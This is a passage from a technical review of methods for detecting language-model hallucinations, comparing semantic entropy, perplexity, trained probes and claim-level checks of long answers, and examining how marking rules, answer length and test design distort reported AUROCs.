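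Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question sets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. Among 17 scores, the unsupervised version of CES had an average rank of 6.29, close to the best score's 6.16. The differences between CES and semantic entropy, Kernel Language Entropy, EigenScore and effective rank were not statistically significant. For two of the models, the published AUROCs average out as follows over the eight question sets:

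| Model | CES, unsupervised | Perplexity | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.678 | 0.674 | 0.624 | 0.640 |

CES is competitive with scores that need several samples, but so is perplexity, which is simpler and needs no reference answers. The small lead of CES over perplexity may also be overstated, because Villani and colleagues built the reference distribution from the same 500 answers on which they measured the AUROC. They also compared 44 ways of summarizing the token entropies, and their formula ranked best, so some of its advantage may not carry over to new data.

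The researchers prove that CES separates wrong from right answers almost perfectly as answers get longer, if the two kinds of answer have different entropy distributions and token entropies are independent. They concede that independence does not strictly hold. In practice, the distributions also overlap heavily. In the median experiment, the share of tokens below any given entropy differed between right and wrong answers by at most 10 percentage points. CES loses power on answers of fewer than ten tokens, and it cannot detect errors with the same token entropies as correct answers.

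### Whether more information makes a better detector

In their analysis of November 2026, Liang and colleagues, most of whom work at University College London, arrange the places where a score can observe uncertainty in order of the information they carry:

1. the separate updates that the model's components add to the hidden state
2. the hidden state
3. the token probabilities
4. the distribution of answers over meanings

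A program can compute a hidden state from the components' updates, token probabilities from the hidden state, and meanings from the wording of answers, but it cannot reverse any of these steps. The hidden state is the sum of the updates, and each component's contribution cannot be recovered from that sum. The model normalizes the hidden state before computing token probabilities, so doubling the state leaves them unchanged. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording. EigenScore and the probes from Kossen's group use the hidden state, CES uses token probabilities, and semantic entropy uses meanings.

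Token probabilities are computed from hidden states, so the best possible detector that reads hidden states must be at least as good as the best possible one that reads only token probabilities. A particular detector that reads hidden states may still do no better, because it may be unable to use all the information they contain. For example, a question and the model's weights determine the probability of every answer, so in principle they contain all the information needed to compute the semantic entropy, but extracting it requires running the model. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish the information that an observation contains from the information that an estimator can use.

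They measured the usable part by training probes to predict errors on 3,000 questions from each of three collections. The starting point was eight features computed from the meanings of a greedy answer and 20 samples, such as semantic entropy and the size of the largest cluster. They then added ten features from the token probabilities, a compressed hidden state, and finally features of the attention patterns and layer updates. Each column in this table therefore includes everything to its left:

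| Questions and model | Meanings | + token probabilities | + hidden state | + updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
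| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

Across three models, the third being the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the full set of features raised the AUROC by between 0.004 and 0.039 over meanings alone. Adding features lowered the AUROC in three of the 27 steps from one column to the next, including for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA. An ideal detector could ignore unhelpful features, so these drops reflect the difficulty of learning from limited data. Every column includes the 20 samples, so the experiment does not show that a probe on one hidden state can replace sampling.

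Established scores extracted less information than these probes did. Semantic entropy captured most of the usable signal in the meanings of sampled answers. A simplified attention-based score fell furthest short because, although it uses the most informative signals, it takes them from only one attention head per layer.

Some of the extra information is also redundant. Liang and colleagues split the hidden state into a part that strongly affects the token probabilities and a remainder that barely does. A probe on the remainder alone predicted errors well, but a probe on both parts was hardly better than one on the first part alone. Finding a signal in some part of the model therefore does not show that the signal would improve an existing detector.

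Hidden states helped most with confident errors. When Liang and colleagues removed the questions on which the model had the lowest token confidence, errors became harder to predict from every set of features, but the advantage of hidden states over token probabilities grew on TriviaQA and PopQA. Their mathematics example shows how this can happen. The samples agreed on a wrong answer, so semantic entropy was low, but the hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

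## Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography or summary makes many claims, often a mix of true and false ones. Computing semantic entropy over whole paragraphs does not work, because two paragraphs almost never entail each other. Suppose a model writes ten short biographies of Olsen, the bridge designer. One mentions a childhood in Bergen, another a bridge and a third a prize. All of this may be true, but each biography forms its own cluster, so the score is as high as if they all contradicted one another.

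Resampling one sentence at a time has the same fault. Farquhar and colleagues explain that regenerating a sentence from the text before it often produces versions about different subjects, such as family in one sample and profession in the next. The variation then reflects uncertainty about which fact to mention next, not about the facts themselves. They solve this by turning each claim back into questions.

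### From a paragraph to questions

The procedure takes five steps:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph, each as a separate sentence.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer. It sees the preceding text, and its instructions rule out yes-no questions and questions that give away facts from the claim.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
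4. The program clusters the three new answers together with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
5. It averages the entropy over the six questions.

The original claim and the three new answers can form only five combinations of cluster sizes, with entropies of 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39. When the new answers agree with one another but not with the claim, including the claim raises the entropy from 0 to 0.56. But a true claim also scores 0.56 if the model consistently misunderstands the question.

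Averaging can hide an error in part of a claim. Suppose that only the year is invented in the claim "Olsen designed the bridge in 1931". If one of the six questions asks for the year and draws three different wrong answers, its entropy is 1.39. If the other five have an entropy of 0, the claim scores only 0.23. Farquhar and colleagues call question writing the main source of errors in the procedure. They run the question-writing prompt twice, for three questions each time, because the questions sometimes miss obvious aspects of a claim.

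The researchers tested the procedure in 2024 on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies averaged 442 characters and contained 150 claims in total, of which they marked 45 as false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than two alternatives. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other showed GPT-4 the newly sampled answers before asking whether the claim was true. The second method was slightly more accurate than semantic entropy once the system rejected more than 20% of the claims.

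The test covered only 150 claims, 45 of them false, so an AUROC near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.08, and more if errors within a biography are related. The method also takes a lot of computation because it generates 18 new answers per claim, or nearly 130 for an average biography.

### Questions or whole samples

Another approach, which needs less computation, resamples the whole answer several times and counts how many samples support each claim, much as SelfCheckGPT does for sentences. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the question method on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, using 500 biographies and 400 questions on science and geography. A third method links claims to the samples that entail them and measures how central each claim is in the resulting network.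 The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models for the best version of each method. The last column is calculated from the paper's formulas for the computation each method needs, assuming an answer with 25 claims.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from ten whole samples | 0.724–0.794 | 0.669–0.718 | 11 |
| Network of claims and samples | 0.727–0.800 | 0.664–0.716 | 31 |
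| One question per claim, six answers | 0.618–0.654 | 0.555–0.590 | 176 |

The question method required the most computation and performed worst. Bouchard and colleagues attribute its poor performance partly to the size of the claims. Their program splits text into single facts, such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, and disagreement among them does not indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one correct answer, but the question suggests it. The full sentence listing all her professions leads to a better question. The claims in the GPT-4 biographies often contained several such facts, which may have helped the original procedure.

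Asking only one question per claim may also have hurt performance. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) reports that averaging over five questions improved nearly all the scores it tested. Even so, the scores did worse on claims from long answers than on short trivia answers.

Zhao and colleagues got much better results with discrete semantic entropy adapted to long answers. On 7,407 claims from biographies and other texts about Wikipedia subjects, its AUROC was 0.784 and 0.791 for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.832 and 0.848 for Gemini 3 Flash. Their own score, SeSE, had AUROCs from 0.811 to 0.859. For long answers, SeSE builds a network of claims and samples and assigns low uncertainty to claims in its densely connected parts. Zhao and colleagues judged entailment with GPT-5-mini, while Bouchard and colleagues used a small entailment model, so the choice of entailment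 judge may explain as much of the gap between the two studies as the method does.

### How one false claim leads to another

Claims in a long answer depend on one another. Once a model has written that an engineer was an architect, the rest of the biography tends to fit that mistake. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied such runs of false claims in models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families. The study used Claude to extract the claims from each answer and search the web for support, and counted a claim as a fabrication if Claude found none.

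In Qwen3-8B's answers, 50% of the claims right after a fabrication were also fabrications, compared with 29% of those right after a supported claim. The ratio between these rates rose with model size, from 1.08 for Qwen3-0.6B to 1.71 for Qwen3-8B. To limit the effect of topic difficulty, Chakrabarti counted only answers that contained both kinds of claim.

That control is incomplete. Suppose 20% of claims are fabricated in half of the answers and 80% in the other half, and no claim affects the next. The next claim is then fabricated 68% of the time after a fabrication and 32% of the time after a supported claim, a ratio of 2.1. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) offers two other possible reasons why errors increase later in an answer: the growing text is harder to keep consistent, and the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably.

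To look for a direct effect, Chakrabarti compared each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model, which the paper calls an oracle although it can also be wrong. For each token x that the smaller model might choose, the disagreement is

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln q(x)

where p is the smaller model's probability and q is the stronger model's. Averaged over the smaller model's choices, δ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Chakrabarti calls the variance of δ the decoding risk.

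Suppose the smaller model gives "Olsen" a probability of 0.9 and "Peeters" 0.1. If the stronger model gives the same probabilities, δ is zero for both names. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, δ is −0.10 for "Olsen" and 2.30 for "Peeters", with a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.72. The smaller model's entropy is 0.33 in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the difference between the models.

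All three quantities jumped at the first token of the first fabrication. For Qwen3-8B, scored against Qwen3-14B, token entropy rose from 0.57 to 1.39, but it lost half of that rise within 0.2 tokens, according to a fitted curve. The standard deviation of δ took 4.4 tokens to lose half of its rise. Chakrabarti concludes that the model looks confident again while the risk persists. But the difference lasts only a few words. Both measures settled about 10% above their levels before the fabrication, token entropy at 0.63 (up from 0.57) and the standard deviation at 0.82 (up from 0.75).

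An intervention gives stronger evidence that decoding contributes to later errors. At points where the smaller model badly underrated the stronger model's preferred token, a program narrowed the spread of δ without changing its mean. The share of fabrications in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74% across six models. These figures are an upper limit because Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The method also needs the stronger model at every step. In a second test, the program intervened only between two consecutive fabrications and prevented 21 to 60% of the second ones. But since the second claim in every pair was already a fabrication, resampling the text would have removed some of them anyway.

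### Semantic entropy after the first fabrication

Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy flags the later fabrications. For each prompt, the model had written 25 answers. An entailment model judged whether each answer entailed a given claim, contradicted it or was neutral. These three stances served as the clusters, and their entropy was the claim's score. The table gives the average scores for fabrications only:

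| Model | First fabrication | Those directly following | Number of first fabrications | Number following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

The average was 28 to 34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another. Across the four models, these outnumbered first fabrications by nearly four to one, and the ratio fell with model size, from 6.0 for the smallest model to 2.2 for the largest.

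The table cannot establish that semantic entropy is "blind" to the later fabrications, as Chakrabarti describes it. A detector has to separate false claims from true ones, and the table includes no true claims. If true claims also score lower late in an answer than early on, the AUROC could be the same for later claims as for early ones, or even higher. Chakrabarti acknowledges that detectors still need to be compared directly on the later claims.

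Sorting answers into three stances also discards much of the disagreement that semantic entropy normally measures. Suppose one of 25 answers says that Olsen was born in Bergen, and the other 24 each name a different city. Ordinary semantic entropy would be ln 25 = 3.22. With the three stances, the score is only 0.17, because one answer entails the claim and the program puts the 24 that contradict it in a single cluster, even though they also contradict each other.

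Omissions have the same effect. If the other 24 answers do not mention Olsen's birthplace, the entailment model will probably label them neutral, and the score is again 0.17, which is also the average for the later fabrications in Qwen3-8B. Many of those fabrications may be details that appear in only one answer, such as the name of an invented prize. A low score would then reflect how rarely the detail appears, not how confident the model is. The share of answers in each stance would help to show whether this is the case, but the paper reports only the entropy.

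The quick fall in token entropy doesn't explain the lower scores either. Token entropy fell as the model continued a text that already contained a fabrication. The 25 answers all start from the original prompt, so most of them might not contain that fabrication.

The support score from the previous comparison handles both examples better. Only one answer in 25 supports the Bergen claim, so its support is 0.04 and the program would flag it. However, a true but obscure fact that the model rarely mentions would also have low support.

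### Asking outside the text

Asking about Olsen's birthplace makes every new answer address the claim, so omissions are no longer a problem. In the original procedure, earlier mistakes can still affect the new answers, because the prompt includes the text written so far. If that text describes an engineer as an architect, the model may answer every later question as if this were true.

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) asks the questions in a separate session, where the model sees the user's original request but none of the biography. In the paper's example, Llama-3.3-70B wrote five biographies of Rory Byrne, a racing-car designer. Three described him as an Irish architect. One of these three also invented a firm, a tower and two awards, and all 11 of its claims were false. When asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. Together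 with the original claim, these answers form two clusters of two, so the disagreement shows up as a semantic entropy of 0.69.

However, the model repeated the mistake outside the text. Asked which award Byrne had received, it named architecture medals all three times. Two of these answers agreed and none matched the award in the biography, so the entropy would be 1.04, high enough to flag the claim. But the question could have several correct answers even for a real architect.

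IUQ combines two signals: how many of the five sampled answers support a claim, and how far the separate answers contradict that claim and the ones before it. Its average AUROC over six models was 0.864 on biographies, against 0.833 for support alone. On a broader set of topics, it was 0.740 against 0.723. Token entropy computed from the separate answers alone did much worse than support, at 0.705 and 0.600. (The published formula multiplies support by contradiction and calls the result uncertainty. For the same amount of contradiction, it would rate a well-supported claim as more uncertain than a poorly supported one, so an implementation should reverse the support term.)

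Fan and colleagues attribute the gain to detecting claims that the model invented to fit its earlier text. As a control, they compared the separate answers with the claims that came after the one being tested, and the average on biographies fell to 0.846. But this control apparently also leaves out the tested claim itself, so the drop may come from losing that comparison rather than the earlier context.

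Leaving out the text also makes questions harder to write. A question about the invented tower has to name it, and a question like "What certification does the Arkangel Tower hold?" assumes that the tower exists. A program can reduce this problem by first asking which buildings Byrne designed.

Fan and colleagues do not report separate results for first and later false claims, so their gains do not show whether fresh questions solve the problem that Chakrabarti describes. A direct test would be to question the model about true and false claims that follow a fabrication, both with and without the preceding text, and compare the two AUROCs.

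## Testing a detector against right and wrong answers

A detector's AUROC also depends on the questions, the language model and the rule for marking answers right or wrong. Three comparisons of semantic entropy with other scores show how much these choices matter. Semantic entropy ranked highest in the first comparison. In the second, it ranked highest only after the researchers replaced the marking rule, and in the third it ranked close to last.

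### The original comparison

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five question sets, or 30 combinations, with ten samples per question. The table gives the average AUROCs:

| Score | Evidence it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | meanings of the samples | 0.790 |
| P(True) | the model's verdict on its own answer | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | probabilities of the samples, without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
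| Embedding regression | the final hidden state | 0.687 |

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Show the model the question, the sampled answers and its most probable answer.
3. Ask whether the most probable answer is (a) true or (b) false.
4. Take the probability of "a" as the model's confidence.

In this test, the prompt also included up to 20 other questions with marked answers. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might become more competitive when used with very capable models.

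Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. With 400 questions, half answered wrongly, a single AUROC near 0.79 has a margin of error of about 0.04. An average lead of 0.09 across 30 combinations is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

Embedding regression is a correctness probe, so it could also have detected consistent errors. Farquhar and colleagues take its lower AUROC as a sign that confabulations are a main category of errors. This evidence is weak, because the probe had only 400 training answers per question set and may have needed more.

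### How marking errors change an AUROC

Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 mark these answers, but many other papers relied on word overlap with a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) marked each answer both ways. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered the questions, which came from TriviaQA, SQuAD and real Google searches, with 3,610 to 4,150 in each set.

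Their word-overlap rule was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. An answer counted as wrong if its F1 score was below 0.3. If the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, then

F1 = 2/(n + 1)

An answer's F1 against a one-word reference is below 0.3 whenever the answer has six or more words. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". The answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has 12 words and an F1 of 0.15, so the rule marks it wrong. In another example, the incorrect answer "23 episodes" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so the rule marks it right.

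The second rule asked GPT-4o-mini whether each answer was correct. For Mistral on Google searches, accuracy was 7.8% according to word overlap and 39.0% according to this judge. The table shows what the change did to the average AUROC over the three question sets:

| Score | Llama, word overlap | Llama, LLM judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
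| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Answer length was the best detector in the table with word overlap. Semantic entropy was the best with the judge, although its AUROC for Mistral also fell by 7 points.

Marking errors that have nothing to do with the detector's score pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose that a share a of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and a share b of those marked right are actually wrong. Then

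measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

If both shares are 10%, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.78. Word overlap is worse because its errors depend on length. It marks long correct answers as wrong, so any score that rises with length appears to detect errors. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers to the Google searches, an AUROC based on word overlap rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the content was the same.

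Janiak and colleagues' headline figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC for Mistral on Google searches. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a 31% drop. They appear to have divided by the final value instead of the starting one. Perplexity's lead over chance is a more informative measure, since a useless score has an AUROC of 0.5. That lead fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of 76%. For Llama, perplexity's average AUROC did not fall.

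To check the judge, three people marked each of 200 answers that Mistral gave to the Google searches. They agreed with 74% of the judge's "wrong" marks and 40% of word overlap's. Janiak and colleagues say they chose answers where the two rules conflicted, so both rules would probably do better on a random sample. But the rules must have agreed on some of the 200 answers, because they could not otherwise both have the published recall of 95.7%. The comparison is a good reason to abandon word overlap, but it does not measure how often the judge is wrong on ordinary answers.

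### Answer length as a confound

Even when the judge marked the answers, wrong ones tended to be longer than right ones. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds detail to keep an invented answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. Length is therefore a legitimate clue, but an unreliable one, since a user can change it by asking for a brief reply.

Some detectors may succeed largely because their scores track answer length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. One can test for this by computing the AUROC using only pairs of right and wrong answers of similar length. If it falls to 0.5, the score was measuring little besides length.

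Semantic entropy had a higher average than simple length measures in all four combinations of model and prompt, though Janiak and colleagues' claim that length measures rival or exceed it is true for some question sets. The results were closest when the prompt included five example questions with short answers. With that prompt, the standard deviation of the lengths of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.751 for Llama, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. The length measure needs the same samples but no entailment model, so grouping the answers by meaning improved the AUROC by only 0.022.

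### A benchmark where semantic entropy did badly

Li and colleagues ran the 16 detectors in OpenHalDet on 17 datasets. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight question-answering datasets. Self-evaluation is a simpler version of P(True) that shows the model its own answer but no other samples. The last column gives the AUROC of the trained probe that scored highest for each model, chosen after the test.

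| Model | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Perplexity | Self-evaluation | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.716 | 0.820 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.660 | 0.698 | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.666 | 0.769 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.587 | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.739 | 0.783 |

Semantic entropy performed worse than perplexity for every model and took far longer to compute. In a timing test on the smallest model, processing up to 100 examples took 444 seconds with semantic entropy and 4.5 seconds with perplexity.

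The probes had an advantage over the other scores because Li and colleagues trained them on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another part of it. For TriviaQA, that means about 5,900 marked answers, compared with the 400 that Farquhar and colleagues used. The experiments with semantic entropy probes showed that a correctness probe can lose much of its accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

Several differences from the earlier tests could explain semantic entropy's low scores.

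**Types of question.** Two of the eight datasets are multiple-choice, a format that Farquhar and colleagues avoided. But leaving them out raises semantic entropy's average by at most 2.4 points for any model, and barely raises it for the two Llama models. Other datasets supply a passage with the question, so an error may be a misreading of the passage that the model repeats. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and semantic entropy's AUROC on them was only 0.54 to 0.60.

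Li and colleagues exclude refusals, while Janiak and colleagues count them as errors. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on real answers, and a quarter of the responses counted as errors are refusals. Counting the refusals lowers the AUROC to 0.60 if they all get the lowest uncertainty score and raises it to 0.85 if they all get the highest. The choice could matter on SQuAD, where Llama refused 22% of the questions when the prompt included examples.

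Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten. They also grouped the answers with the entailment model RoBERTa-large because the usual DeBERTa model did not run on their system. Farquhar and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 for these question sets.

### The same model and questions in two studies

Janiak and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, as did Li and colleagues, so their results on this dataset can be compared without differences in model or type of question. The first two rows are from Janiak and colleagues and the last is from Li and colleagues.

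| Set-up | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, no example questions | 0.832 | 0.789 |
| Ten samples, five example questions | 0.849 | 0.826 |
| Five samples | 0.709 | 0.910 |

Semantic entropy scores 12 points lower in the last row than in the first, and perplexity scores 12 points higher. Refusals cannot explain the drop. Without example questions, Llama refused only 39 of the 3,842 questions, and these refusals made up 3.5% of the responses that Janiak and colleagues counted as errors. Leaving the refusals out would put semantic entropy's AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86.

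The number of samples and the entailment model do not fully explain the drop either. The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples and the same kind of RoBERTa model, and its AUROC on these questions was 0.920. Unlike semantic entropy, it compares the samples with the main answer, which is the one Li and colleagues marked. The five scores that use only the samples, including semantic entropy, had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.76.

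For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on the same dataset, the scores that use only samples reached 0.79 to 0.83, almost as high as SelfCheckGPT's 0.845. A detector therefore does not always have to look at the main answer, and the weakness seems specific to the samples from the 8B model. Those samples may have differed from the main answers in format or in some other way, but the published details are not enough to tell.

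Other work also suggests that 0.709 is unusually low. Liang and colleagues' probe, which combined several features of the meanings of 20 samples, reached 0.882 with this model on TriviaQA. OpenHalDet is good evidence that any comparison should include perplexity and trained probes, but weaker evidence about how well semantic entropy can perform.

### Tasks beyond question answering

OpenHalDet also covers tasks on which few researchers have tested these scores. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B, with the best of all the detectors in the last column:

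| Task | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 0.513 | 0.708 | 0.713 | 0.802 |
| Summaries | 0.521 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.677 |
| Math word problems | 0.509 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 0.841 |
| Science problems | 0.613 | 0.645 | 0.526 | 0.805 |
| Code | 0.666 | 0.638 | 0.554 | 0.721 |
| Choosing and calling software tools | 0.602 | 0.832 | 0.665 | 0.932 |

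On math problems, semantic entropy did no better than chance. The samples still contained information about which answers were right, since the other four scores that use only the samples had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.76. One likely cause of the failure is that worked solutions, like whole paragraphs, rarely entail each other, so nearly every solution forms its own cluster.

The formula for weighting the samples may have made this worse. Li and colleagues weight each sample by its probability and appear to use the total for the whole answer, without length normalization. These totals can differ greatly between long answers. If two contradictory solutions have log-probabilities of −20 and −30, the first gets more than 99.99% of the weight and the entropy is 0.0005. The discrete version, which counts each solution equally, would give 0.69. It is therefore worth trying for long answers, preferably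 on the final results alone.

The marks are also less certain for some of these tasks. GPT-4o-mini marked the code by comparing it with reference solutions instead of running it, which would have been a more direct test. One of the two coding datasets, HumanEval, had only 33 test examples. For Llama-3.2-3B, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on HumanEval was 0.526, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.76. On TriviaQA, which had 1,964 test examples, the same detector's interval was narrower, from 0.83 to 0.86.

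### Scores that point the wrong way

An AUROC below 0.5 means right answers tend to get higher uncertainty scores than wrong ones. *HalluScan* reports AUROCs below 0.5 for semantic entropy and two other detectors, in a test of 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The best detector in that test, self-evaluation, reached only 0.688.

Combining questions from different domains can produce such a reversal. In HalluScan, the hallucination rate differed by a factor of 37 between domains. Suppose one domain has 90 wrong answers out of 100 and another has 10 out of 100. A detector gives every answer in the first domain a score of 0 and every answer in the second a score of 1, perhaps because the second domain's answers are longer. Its AUROC is 0.5 within each domain, which makes it useless there, but 0.10 over all 200 answers. If the scores were swapped, the overall AUROC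 would be 0.90, and the detector would look excellent even though it only distinguished between the domains.

Li and colleagues use the test set to choose each score's direction, meaning whether a high score indicates a right or a wrong answer. If they reverse every score that does worse than chance, an AUROC of 0.45 becomes 0.55, which would explain why none of their published results is below 0.5. This practice inflates the results of weak detectors, especially on small datasets. With 33 test examples, about half of them wrong, a random score would have an average AUROC of about 0.58 after such reversals. A user has no labelled test set, so the direction has to be fixed in advance.

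### Languages other than English

Models make many more errors in languages for which they have little training data. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* tests whether detectors also get worse in these languages. The researchers asked four models questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Some questions asked for simple facts, such as the capital of a county. Others were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, which were not available in Urdu. The researchers compared semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT with probes that read the model's internal states.

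For questions about capitals, average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 28% in Bengali. When a probe was trained and tested in the same language, its AUROC fell only from 0.79 to about 0.74. Semantic entropy's AUROC changed by about 10 points. The probes outperformed both sampling methods in every language.

The researchers conclude that detectors are much more robust than the models. They base this on the ratio of the change in accuracy to the change in AUROC, but the two measures have different chance levels, with guessing giving 25% accuracy on four-option questions and an AUROC of 0.5. On humanities questions, accuracy fell from 66% in English to about 42% in Bengali, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.79 to about 0.62. The model and the detector therefore both lost about 60% of their advantage over chance. The claim of robustness fits the results on factual questions but not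 those on humanities questions.

On the factual questions, marking errors may account for part of the detectors' decline. The researchers marked an answer right if it contained the reference answer. When they checked samples by hand, the marks were correct more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% in the other languages. Suppose the error rates are 5% and 12%, and the errors are unrelated to the detector's score and equally common among right and wrong marks. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 in every language would then have a measured AUROC of 0.77 in English and 0.73 in the other languages, by the formula above.

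Unlike semantic entropy, probes need training, and those trained only in English did not transfer well to other languages. For capitals, the average AUROC of a probe on attention outputs fell from 0.80 in English to about 0.52 in Urdu, which is barely better than guessing. Training on all five languages together raised the Urdu figure to 0.67, close to the 0.70 of a probe trained on Urdu alone.

### A checklist for a reported AUROC

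1. Find out who or what marked the answers, and whether people checked a random sample of the marks. Distrust results based on word overlap if the answers are longer than a few words.
2. Look for perplexity, answer length and self-evaluation among the rival detectors. They cost little, so a more expensive score should beat them clearly.
3. Compare the results for the rival detectors with those in other papers on the same model and questions. A new score can look good because its rivals were badly implemented.
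4. Check whether refusals count as errors, and what uncertainty score they receive.
5. Ask for a separate AUROC for each model and type of question, as well as the average.
6. Look at the number of right and wrong answers, not just the total. For two detectors tested on the same answers, the confidence interval that matters is the one for the difference between their AUROCs.
7. Make sure that the researchers chose the direction of the score, the layer, the temperature and any other settings without using the test answers.
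8. For a trained probe, look for a test on a dataset or language that it did not see in training.

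## Whether disagreement rises where knowledge runs out

Detecting whether a model has learned a fact is different from detecting whether its answer is right, because a guess is sometimes right and a model can misread a question about a fact it has learned. A high disagreement score on a lucky guess correctly flags missing knowledge, but it counts as a false alarm if the score is used to detect errors.

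Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether the entropy of a model's answers marks what it does not know. For each question, they drew 200 answers at temperature 1 and averaged their negative log-probabilities:

H(A|Q) ≈ −(1/200) Σ ln P(answer | question)

Kadavath and colleagues estimated entropy over the wordings of a model's answers, without grouping the answers by meaning. On TriviaQA, a 52-billion-parameter model had lower average entropy on questions it answered correctly than on those it got wrong. They plot the two distributions but do not quantify the overlap.

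They also found that lower entropy went with a higher success rate on the programming problems in HumanEval. But the AUROC fell as the models grew. Larger models solved harder problems and often wrote several different correct programs, so their answers varied even when they could solve the problem. The researchers concluded that answer entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer.

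Two features of the test made HumanEval especially hard for this score. First, the formula treats differently written programs as different answers and sums uncertainty over all tokens. If each token contributes 0.1 nats, a five-token trivia answer has an entropy of 0.5 nats and a 200-token program has an entropy of 20. Grouping programs by what they do, as *Functional Entropy* does, would remove much of this variation. Second, a problem counted as solved if ten attempts were more likely than not to include a correct program. A model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts meets that standard, so the "known" group could include problems on which nearly every program was wrong. The result is a good reason to distrust entropy over wordings, but weaker evidence against semantic entropy.

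### Why guesses should scatter

A language model is pretrained to predict the next token of existing text. Its loss is the average negative log-probability it gave to the tokens that came next. Suppose the text contains many people's birthdays, which the model has no way to work out. If each date counts as a single prediction, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 days has a loss of ln 365 = 5.90. If it puts 90% on 1 January and spreads the rest evenly over the other days, the average loss rises to 8.18. Training therefore favours guesses that vary as widely as the true dates. If the model has learned a person's birthday, it gets the lowest loss by putting nearly all its probability on that date.

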